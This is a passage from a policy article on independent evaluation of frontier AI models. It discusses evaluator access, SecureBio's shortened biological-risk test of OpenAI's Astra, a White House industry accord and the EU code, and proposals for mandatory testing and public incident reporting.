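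The researchers compared AI testing with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They concluded that formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up could make companies respond more consistently. For example, a short response rule could give a developer 30 days to tell the evaluator that it has fixed a fault, will fix it by a certain date or disagrees. The evaluator could then publish the answer without the dangerous details.

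Access alone is of limited use to an overseer. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make the results useful now that companies have promised to let evaluators in. SecureBio's test of OpenAI's Astra model shows this limit. NPR reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days before release, but SecureBio got four. Under the standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio cut the scope of its work to fit the time it had.

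SecureBio, an independent group, tested OpenAI's Astra for biological risks for four days. OpenAI could truthfully tell the public that the model had been independently tested, but the statement would be much less reassuring if it included the length of the test. SecureBio published that length, and the EU code would require OpenAI to give the AI Office a description of the evaluator's access. The White House accord requires neither disclosure, so a company could meet its auditor pledge with an equally short review.

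### The developers' reply

Developers say they want outside testing and that the accord is only a first step. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says such evaluations add evidence for claims about what models can do and how well safeguards work. Zuckerberg told reporters after the White House meeting that the accord "isn't the only thing we will ever do". AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* notes that the accord allows for later laws, but that the companies already did some of what it asks or had promised to.

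Developers are more cautious about making outside review automatic. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from an industry group whose founders include Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, recommends outside assessments "where appropriate" as a supplement to a company's own. A fair argument for this is that few outsiders can competently test for biological weapons, and requiring a full review of every small update would take up their time with models that hardly differ from the previous version. But if the developer decides when a review is appropriate, it can skip the one it has most reason to fear.

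A developer could respond to the Belfer study by saying that it often fixes a fault without announcing it, because announcing it would tell attackers what to try on older versions. That is a good reason to delay the details, but it doesn't explain why a company couldn't confirm months later that it had acted.

Amodei signed the accord but argued in November that only a law can make every company comply, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). He wants mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed independent organizations, a regulator that can block dangerous models, and public reports of serious incidents. Public reports would go further than the EU code, which keeps incident reports confidential. If a company had to publish its first report within days, its lawyers would want to remove every uncertain detail, and the regulator would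 lose the early guesses that the EU's three stages are meant to collect. A law could avoid this by keeping the first report private and making the final one public.
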